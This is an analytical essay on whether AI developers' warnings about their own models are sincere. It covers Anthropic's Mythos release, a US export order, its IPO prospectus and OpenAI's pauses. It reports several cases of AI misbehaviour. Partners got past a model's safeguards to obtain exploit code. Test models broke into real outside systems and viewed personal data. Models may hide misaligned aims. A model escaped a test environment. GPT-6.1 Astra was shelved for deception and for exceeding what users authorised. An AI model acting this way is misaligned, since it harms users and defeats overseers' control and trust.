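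Restricted access, which began as a temporary arrangement with free credits, has also outlasted the emergency and become a regular part of Anthropic's business. In October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version is available to vetted defenders and life scientists. Some form of vetting would probably be necessary even if the company made no money from restricted access.

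### The export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the most important safeguard, a set of smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the model from answering if a conversation looks like an attack. The company deliberately set these systems to block many harmless requests too, and customers complained.

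Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that had invested billions in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Dario Amodei told the administration in several calls that the method was narrow and did not unlock the model's abilities in general.

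The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted.

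Anthropic then tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders can repeat the test on the models that are on sale. Anthropic also says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong even before the order.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard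 Lutnick, had made lifting the order conditional on such cooperation.

Besides losing nearly three weeks of Fable 5 sales, Anthropic may have lost some trust abroad. British MP Al Carns said hospitals and companies in his country had been using the model when it became unavailable, and French politicians called for European alternatives. Foreign customers now had a reason to hesitate before relying on Anthropic or any other American developer.

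These losses are only partial evidence that Anthropic was sincere in April. A loss is evidence of sincerity if the speaker expects it and speaks anyway, and Anthropic seems not to have expected these, since it called the order a misunderstanding. But it had some warning that officials might use its words against it. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* recalls that in February the Defense Department had taken action against the company in a dispute over the military use of its models. Anthropic therefore took a risk when it announced that its new product threatened national security.

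Withholding Mythos Preview for two months was a clearer cost, because Anthropic chose to give up general sales of its best model while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. That is better evidence of sincerity, unless the company thought the publicity was worth more than the sales or didn't have enough computers to serve everybody.

### Whether the warnings invited the order

Some people think Anthropic brought the order on itself. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company invited scrutiny by "loudly flagging" what Mythos could do. If so, Anthropic's warning was a true statement that hurt its own interests. But officials gave other reasons for the order.

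The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had earlier accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, gave the fullest account the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further reason, a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't mentioned China in their conversations about the fault. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion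 risks" when he withdrew the controls.

In his post, reproduced in *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026), Sacks reminded readers that Anthropic had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked for regulation. He argued that the company was therefore responsible for repairing any fault, large or small. He didn't say that the government had acted because of Anthropic's warnings.

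The uneven treatment of the two companies gives the theory some support. GPT-5.5 could reproduce what Amazon had found, yet the government left it alone. OpenAI also released its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, while Anthropic was still under the order, and Axios could find no explanation. An administration official had said that other models on the market had not reached Mythos's level. Officials could have got that idea from Anthropic's publicity, but could also have got it from the British tests, which Epoch AI's review broadly supports.

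The dispute with the Defense Department is another possible explanation for the order. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

The administration later intervened with OpenAI too. According to *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, which cites press reports, Altman told employees that OpenAI would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of business customers because the administration had asked it to. Although this was only a request, it suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, not just about the company that had warned the loudest. The warnings probably made the earlier order easier to defend in public, but the evidence that they caused it is much weaker.

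Anthropic had said for some time that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and it repeated this while objecting to the order. It complained that the government had acted without a fair and open procedure. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. In its statement on 30 June, it asked for strong rules that would bind all frontier developers equally. DuPont had also wanted any limits to bind its competitors.

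When a company calls its product a weapon, its opponents can quote the claim against it, whether or not they believe it. Sacks's use of the April warning points to this risk, which theories about fear as marketing tend to leave out. He had long treated Anthropic's alarms as a tactic, and he could hold the company to them without changing his mind.

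## What Anthropic told investors about its own product

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to customers, governments and the press all at once, so outsiders could only guess whom it hoped to impress. On 26 October 2026 it addressed prospective shareholders. It told them that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but put this more cautiously than its chief executive and researchers had in public. It was much less cautious about how powerful and useful AI would become. This counts against the simplest version of the theory that danger sells, although a company selling shares has to disclose serious dangers whether or not they help the sale.

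### Why a prospectus lists remote dangers

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and owners. Its risk factors section lists what could make the shares lose value.

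The SEC doesn't vouch for the statements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to a notice on its cover. The law relies heavily on the threat of lawsuits to keep filings accurate. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false claim about something important to investors or left out something important that it had to include. The company can lose even if its mistake was honest. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they show they took proper care.

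An investor can hardly sue because a danger in the prospectus never came about, so lawyers include remote dangers as well as likely ones. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic had even less choice than most, because Amodei had publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the prospectus had left the subject out, shareholders would have had an obvious case after any serious accident.

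The warning's presence alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers would have been 95% likely to include it if the danger were real and 90% likely if it weren't. The likelihood ratio would be 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. The wording and details are more informative because Anthropic had some freedom in choosing them.

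A prospectus also has a narrow purpose. It covers harm to humanity because that harm might hurt the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the prospectus back to the railway manias and argues that AI needs a second kind, about the risks to everyone other than investors.

### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long. The page counts below come from *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), and the word counts come from *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

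| Company | Words of risk factors | Pages of risk factors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 69,800 | 93 of 335 |
| Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers | 50,400 | – |
| SpaceX | – | 38 of more than 250 |
| Meta | 15,600 | – |

Length is a crude measure of danger, though. Quantinuum's list is nearly three-quarters as long, and hardly anyone considers its computers a threat to civilisation. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff, depending on a few large customers and facing local opposition to data centres.

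The sentence about humanity, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints in full, is cautiously worded. It begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and then lists regulators and others who worry that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers don't build and run it with proper safeguards. Anthropic didn't say in that sentence whether it shared the concern or how likely the outcome was.

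Anthropic was more direct about AI that acts without supervision, writing that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", perhaps because their aims differed from what people intended or because they were trying to preserve themselves. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. One found a password, gained administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had given them.

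Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research. Nolan reports the company's warning that a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work, and that Anthropic may get worse at detecting such aims because its models are getting better at hiding them. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage stating that one model's flaws could pass to its successors, and that the company might notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress only afterward.

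Anthropic also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a disaster. It expected a serious accident with any developer's advanced AI to provoke public anger and sweeping regulation that could hurt its business, even if its own models were not involved.

Some of these statements are better evidence than the sentence about extinction. A break-in is a past event that the affected organisation can confirm or deny, and admitting to one could put off customers. The warning about an uninsurable accident is still a prediction, but it can't have made the shares more attractive.

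### Danger in the sales pitch

The founders' letter and the opening pages, where Anthropic makes its case for the shares, are mostly about AI's power. If Anthropic thought danger attracted investors, it should have emphasised danger there. Anthropic expected AI to change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had. It wrote that AI, if managed well, could bring cures for major diseases within reach and greatly increase economic growth. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that Amodei spoke of an "age of miracles" in the video for investors, and added that the company must manage the risks carefully.

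Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of extinction very seriously, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated the problem of making AI do what people intend as routine. He thought it wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

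The text supports him on extinction. "Concerns have been raised" is a strangely distant way to describe a belief that the chief executive holds and has put a number on. But Anthropic stated plainly that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that users had got round its safeguards.

Others think the danger was part of the pitch. Ortutay wrote for the Associated Press that AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The founders' letter partly supports her. The founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents the danger as a sign of the power. They also said they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, which makes those dangers a reason to trust Anthropic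 over its competitors.

Even so, the founders hardly needed danger to make AI sound powerful, since they had already ranked it above electricity. If fear itself were a strong selling point, they would have had good reason to mention Amodei's 10–25% and little reason to hide behind the passive voice. More plausibly, they were selling power and trustworthiness, and danger helped only where it suggested one or the other.

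This test is imperfect, because potential investors had probably heard Anthropic's warnings for years and didn't need to read them again. Lawyers may also have softened the language. But even if the public warnings had already persuaded investors to buy, the prospectus at least shows that the company didn't think it worthwhile to repeat them as strongly.

Warnings about self-improving AI fit the advertising theory better than warnings about extinction do. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, accused Anthropic of warning the public about this process while presenting it to investors as a "competitive advantage".

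Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, includes a threshold for when AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that in an amendment to the filing on 2 November, the company said it expected it might "imminently" reach this threshold. In another amendment, on 10 November, it said it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A worried reader would take this as a warning, but an investor could take it as a sign that Anthropic was about to pull ahead.

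### Warnings and the terms for slowing down

Anthropic had been less guarded earlier in the year. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described an AI more skilled than the most capable humans, which could work alone for days or weeks and even design robots for its own use. He thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might be only a year or two away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He expected great disruption to jobs and warned that such systems might produce biological agents or weapons. He was both predicting and warning about what his company hoped to sell. In the same essay he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on.

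By June the company was discussing how a slowdown might work. On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. Three days later it published a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI that helps to build its own successors. A passage in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Calls for Pausing Frontier AI Development as It Files for IPO* (2026) warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. Memorandum's *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Contradiction* (2026) criticises the company for issuing this warning in the same week it moved towards selling shares.

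According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic's terms for a pause required all the leading developers to agree and governments around the world to support them. The agreement would have to settle what started a pause, what ended it and who decided. Anthropic also pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly kept training might take the lead.

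These problems are real, and solving them would make a pause more effective. But until everyone else accepts these terms, Anthropic gives up almost nothing by calling for a pause, so the call is weak evidence that the company is sincere.

In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training, partly in response. Such a pause is a stronger signal than the June post because it requires a company to give up more.

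Mowshowitz reads the October filing as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to take the other steps towards slowing down only if the whole industry did. Amodei sounded less conditional when he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq on 19 November. He said Anthropic would pace its training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are ...", and would not bend to business or political pressure.

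Anthropic's record gives some reason to trust the more conditional version. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the Responsible Scaling Policy originally implied that the company would pause if its safety measures fell behind, but also let it revise its commitments if other developers refused to match them. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. According to the essay, Anthropic loosened the policy several times, always at a higher valuation than before. That pattern suggests a connection, but the company's valuation rose throughout those years, so almost any series of changes would fit it.

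### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September, about seven weeks before the company published its prospectus. He accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right. The State of AI reports that Hubinger wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

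Coxon quit a company that was about to hold the largest share sale in history, and any shares he kept would lose value if people took his warning badly. He gained a lot of attention but had no product to sell, and his resignation is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less, but he took a different kind of risk. Companies preparing to sell shares usually want their staff to say as little as possible in public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked that Anthropic would have to list its employees' social media posts as a risk factor. His admission also hurt Anthropic's image as the responsible AI company, because a claim that a company has no plan for controlling AI doesn't make its product sound powerful, as a claim that AI might kill everyone can. Hubinger's reply was therefore closer to a statement against interest than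 anything in Amodei's essay.

Anthropic probably attracts people who already worry about AI, so a survey of a wider group helps a little in judging Hubinger's figure. According to Fortune, the research project AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2022 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control. Hubinger's figure is therefore not eccentric, but his claim is stronger because it was about this decade, while the survey set no deadline.

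Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the statements by saying he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, who had used Anthropic's words about Mythos against it during the export-control dispute, demanded that the share sale wait until Coxon's claims had been investigated.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's risk factors also included its fight with the American military. In February the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Officials have rarely used this label against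 an American company, and it barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude, according to *AI, at a Crossroads*.

Anthropic went to court, and in August a district judge largely agreed with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, because customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

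Anthropic risked more by refusing than it would have by signing a statement or publishing an essay, and it could probably have avoided the dispute by accepting the government's terms. The refusal is therefore good evidence that the company will give up business to keep some of its principles. But the dispute was about limits on how customers may use its models, not about a warning that AI might escape human control. A company could refuse to help with mass surveillance and still think that talk of extinction was nonsense, so the Pentagon case is weak evidence of whether Anthropic believes its largest warning.

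### What investors paid

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but set the price at $83 on 18 November. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale of 980 million shares raised a record $81.3 billion. The price jumped to $111.50 when trading opened the next day (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). It closed at $97.17 (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.76 trillion.

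That was almost exactly in the middle of the expected range. On the day of the October filing, Ro (2026) put expectations at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*. So there is no obvious sign that the risk factors frightened investors away or excited them, though the expectations already reflected years of public warnings.

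Investors who discussed the filing often focused on other things. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) lists five points that people had missed, all about cash, growth or control. One is that Anthropic had earned more in interest on its savings in six months than it had lost from its operations. The founders' special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders can't force the company to take more or fewer precautions. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated purpose of benefiting humanity against profit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for that reason, but other investors made up for any who did.

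Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, or 2.4%, according to Anthropic (2026). Insiders evidently did not use the offering to cash out on a large scale, but this is weak evidence about their beliefs, because companies commonly restrict such sales around an IPO.

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers. After the filing, Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they spread through the stock market, and she worried about Americans' retirement savings.

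An investor can believe the warning about extinction and still buy the shares. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. If that happened, her Anthropic shares would be worthless, but so would supermarket shares and government bonds, so the danger gives her no reason to prefer the supermarket. If an accident instead bankrupted Anthropic but left everyone alive, supermarket shares would keep most of their value. The paragraph about insurance therefore gives her more reason to choose a different investment than the sentence about the end of humanity does.

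## Whether the difference takes AI warnings out of the class

A maker's warning about its own product can be much stronger evidence than a warning from someone who sells protection. The less often a maker would call a harmless product dangerous, the stronger the evidence. A maker with nothing to gain from a false warning would hardly ever give one, but AI companies do have something to gain, so their warnings are probably only slightly stronger evidence than an arms maker's warnings about threats from others. Better evidence comes from people with no stake in the companies and from what the models have done.

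### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Source of the danger | What the warner sold | Gain if believed | Cost of speaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulliner, 1906–09 | Krupp and the German navy | Guns and mountings | Naval orders | Possibly his job | Right about the workshops; forecasts of ships far too high |
| Year 2000 | Old software, some of it the sellers' own | Repairs and advice | Fees and upgrades | Little for consultants; possible lawsuits for vendors | Real faults; forecasts of breakdown badly inflated |
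| McAfee, 2009 | Criminals | Security software | Sales | Almost none | Real crime; unsupported total |
| DuPont, 1986–88 | Its own gases | The gases, later substitutes | A market for substitutes | $600 million a year in sales | Real danger, which DuPont at first understated |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's own model | Nothing yet | Attention and recruits | Criticism | Misuse possible but less imminent than feared |
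| Extinction statement and licences, 2023 | Future models | AI models | Favourable rules | Almost none | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic's own model, soon rivals' too | Access to the model | Customers and publicity | Two months of general sales | Mostly confirmed |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Future models | Shares | Trust, and protection from lawsuits | Possibly a lower share price | Unknown |

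The outcome is known in six of the eight cases, and all six involved some real danger. The warners who were wrong mostly misjudged how large the danger was or when it would come. So even someone who counts AI warnings as inflated threats should expect a real danger of uncertain size, though these well-known cases are not a random sample.

The makers did somewhat better than the remedy sellers, but only three of their five cases have known outcomes, and those three concerned dangers that outsiders could check within a few years. The other two concern human extinction, and a company that is right about software flaws could still be wrong about that. The sceptic's third premise is that a new warning deserves about as much credit as earlier ones of its kind. If AI warnings are taken out of the arms makers' class, there are hardly any earlier warnings of their kind to judge them by.

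### What a warning does to a 5% estimate

A listener without a good record to go on can still work out what a warning would be worth under stated assumptions. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. That figure and the probabilities of warning in the table below are illustrative, not measurements. The rule for updating is:

**New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 15 raises the odds to 15 to 19, which is a probability of 15 ÷ 34, or about 44%.

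| Who gives the warning | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Remedy seller | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | about 6% |
| Producer with nothing to gain | 30% | 2% | 15 | about 44% |
| Producer who gains from seeming powerful | 40% | 20% | 2 | about 10% |

The third speaker is more likely than the second to warn of a real danger, yet its warning is much weaker evidence because it raises ten times as many false alarms. Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter a lot when the rate is low. If the producer with nothing to gain raised a false alarm 4% of the time instead of 2%, its warning would raise the estimate to only about 28%.

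People who argue about AI companies' motives are therefore mostly arguing about this one number, which nobody has measured. The experiments on warnings and sales, which used cigarettes and television programmes, give only a rough idea of whether a false alarm would be profitable. The number probably varies with the kind of danger. Anthropic knew that a government laboratory could test its claims about Mythos within weeks, so a false alarm would have embarrassed the company. A false alarm about extinction is safer for the speaker because nobody can disprove it for years.

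Silence is also evidence. If a remedy seller would warn of a real danger 90% of the time, the seller's silence lowers the 5% estimate to about 2%. A producer's silence lowers it only to about 4%, with either set of figures, because producers often say nothing about real dangers.

Two people who agree completely about Anthropic's motives can still disagree about the risk from AI, because their conclusions depend as much on their starting estimates as on the warning. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a 1% estimate to 2% and a 30% estimate to 46%.

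### Why three companies are not three witnesses

By July 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis broadly agreed about how governments should regulate AI, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), so warnings from their three companies may not be independent evidence. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which would raise 5% to about 30%.

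Multiplying assumes that each company decides separately whether to raise the alarm. If the danger weren't real, the chance of three false alarms would then be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But suppose the companies share a motive, and all raise a false alarm whenever investors reward companies that seem powerful, which is 20% of the time. Then the chance of three false alarms is 20%, the same as the chance of one. If all three would also warn together of a real danger 40% of the time, the combined ratio is still 2, and the second and third warnings leave the estimate at about 10%.

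The truth is probably between these extremes, but the companies have a lot in common. Amodei helped write OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 before he ran Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the language of "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition that employees of several companies signed. OpenAI employees who signed it were therefore partly agreeing with their employer.

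*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group and found the petition striking because it united people from companies that are bitter rivals. Agreement between rivals is good evidence when their interests conflict, but here their interests mostly coincided. The petition asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Slowing down together wouldn't make any company fall behind its rivals.

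The signature of Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, is stronger evidence than most, because he is very unlikely to have been repeating his company's sales message. He signed at about the time that his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was arguing the opposite in the *Wall Street Journal*. Zuckerberg was surprised to find the debate "so filled with doom", according to Semafor.

### Testing the marketing explanation

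Defenders of the companies have three main arguments, each partly right, that the warnings aren't marketing: people worried about AI before the companies existed, some rivals don't warn, and the warnings don't come when the companies need money.

The first has the best support. Elon Musk was warning about AI in 2014, before he helped found OpenAI and long before he ran his own AI company, xAI. Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him that year to ask him to tone the warnings down, according to a book by Cade Metz, as recounted in a freelance journalist's Obsolete Newsletter. Altman's 2015 warning came most of a year before OpenAI began. Researchers with no company to promote had been warning for years before that. Some of them say they told Altman and Musk in person that founding OpenAI would probably increase the danger, according to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase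 status*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligence.

So the executives did not invent the danger to sell a product, but a company can advertise with a fear it didn't invent, as toothpaste makers do with tooth decay. If Altman and Amodei learned the argument from earlier researchers, their repeating it adds little separate evidence, just as senators and generals added none for the $250 billion estimate of stolen intellectual property by quoting one another. They could add evidence from what they have since seen inside their companies.

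The second argument is that if fear sold AI, more sellers would use it. The Obsolete Newsletter collected statements by the heads of the largest technology companies up to December 2024. In 2016, Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2018, Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about the benefits of AI without mentioning extinction. Musk was the only current head of such a company to say explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity.

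People who make this argument sometimes count xAI among the companies that don't warn, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's record of warnings. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and Altman supported an essay in which Amodei asked developers to "pace the frontier". Musk is still an awkward example for both sides, because his early warnings can't have been advertisements for xAI, but he went on to build models after calling for a moratorium in 2023.

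The silence of Meta and Amazon is good evidence that fear isn't a reliable way to sell AI in general, but fear can still help one company against another. Fortune (2026) described Amodei's January essay as both a passionate call to action and a very long marketing message, without calling him insincere. It noted how often he mentioned the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which helps distinguish them from competitors' products. If customers come to believe AI is dangerous, the company with the strongest reputation for being careful gains, while its competitors would prefer that nobody raised the subject.

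This also explains how two complaints about Anthropic can both be true. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which was making business difficult for AI companies and adding to opposition to data centres. On the same podcast, Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to capture regulators. A warning could hurt the whole industry and still help the company that gave it, because every AI company suffers from public hostility but only Anthropic gets the credit for candour. Baker's complaint is therefore good evidence that warnings hurt AI companies, but it doesn't make them statements against Anthropic's own interest.

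In his reply to Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting companies with low revenue or little spending on training. These exemptions protect startups, but they do less to address the worry about a medium-sized challenger that is close to crossing the threshold.

The third argument, about timing, worked better in 2024 than it does now. Both chief executives became more cheerful as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay about how good a world with AI could be, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". If fear attracted investors, it is odd that they moved away from it in those years. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter cynically suggested that Altman had stressed the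 danger while OpenAI needed support and played it down once that was more profitable.

The events of 2026 fit neither the argument nor the cynical reply very well. Anthropic's June call for a shared way to pause, which Quartz reported, came within days of its draft papers for a share sale. On 10 June Amodei asked for government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By August OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares and issuing warnings. So the warnings grew louder as the largest fundraising in the companies' history approached, and Altman was warning again, when he would have kept reassuring people if the cynical reply were right.

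But the warnings also followed frightening events. Mythos had come out in April, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. The timing is weak evidence for either side, because a sincere company and one that wanted publicity before a share sale would both have spoken up that summer. AI companies also raise money so often that nearly any warning will come close to a funding round. The prospectus is a better test because it was meant for investors. Anthropic was more guarded about extinction there than it had been elsewhere.

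### What OpenAI gave up

Acts are harder to fake than warnings. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitored. If the company had only wanted to look careful, it could have spent the money for that computing on advertising.

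On 28 September, the eve of its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some areas but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and accurately reporting to them what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also found what it considered high levels of deception. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had published the story, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

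OpenAI gave up something valuable when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the model as a likely major improvement, especially at working without human help. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI had been selling GPT-6 Astra since the beginning of the month and had released two more models the week before.

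The particular fault also weakens the decision as evidence. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about money might have held the model back too. OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of another model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical", the highest level of danger in its own rules, but released it with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It therefore sold a model with a dangerous but useful ability while holding back one with a dangerous defect. There is a good safety reason for that choice, since a developer can try to block requests for help with hacking but can't easily block a model's habit of misleading its user, though a purely commercial motive would have led to the same choice.

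David Krueger, a Montreal researcher who wants a pause in AI development, welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but said it did little to ease his fears of an existential catastrophe. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes some faults seriously, but much weaker evidence about extinction.

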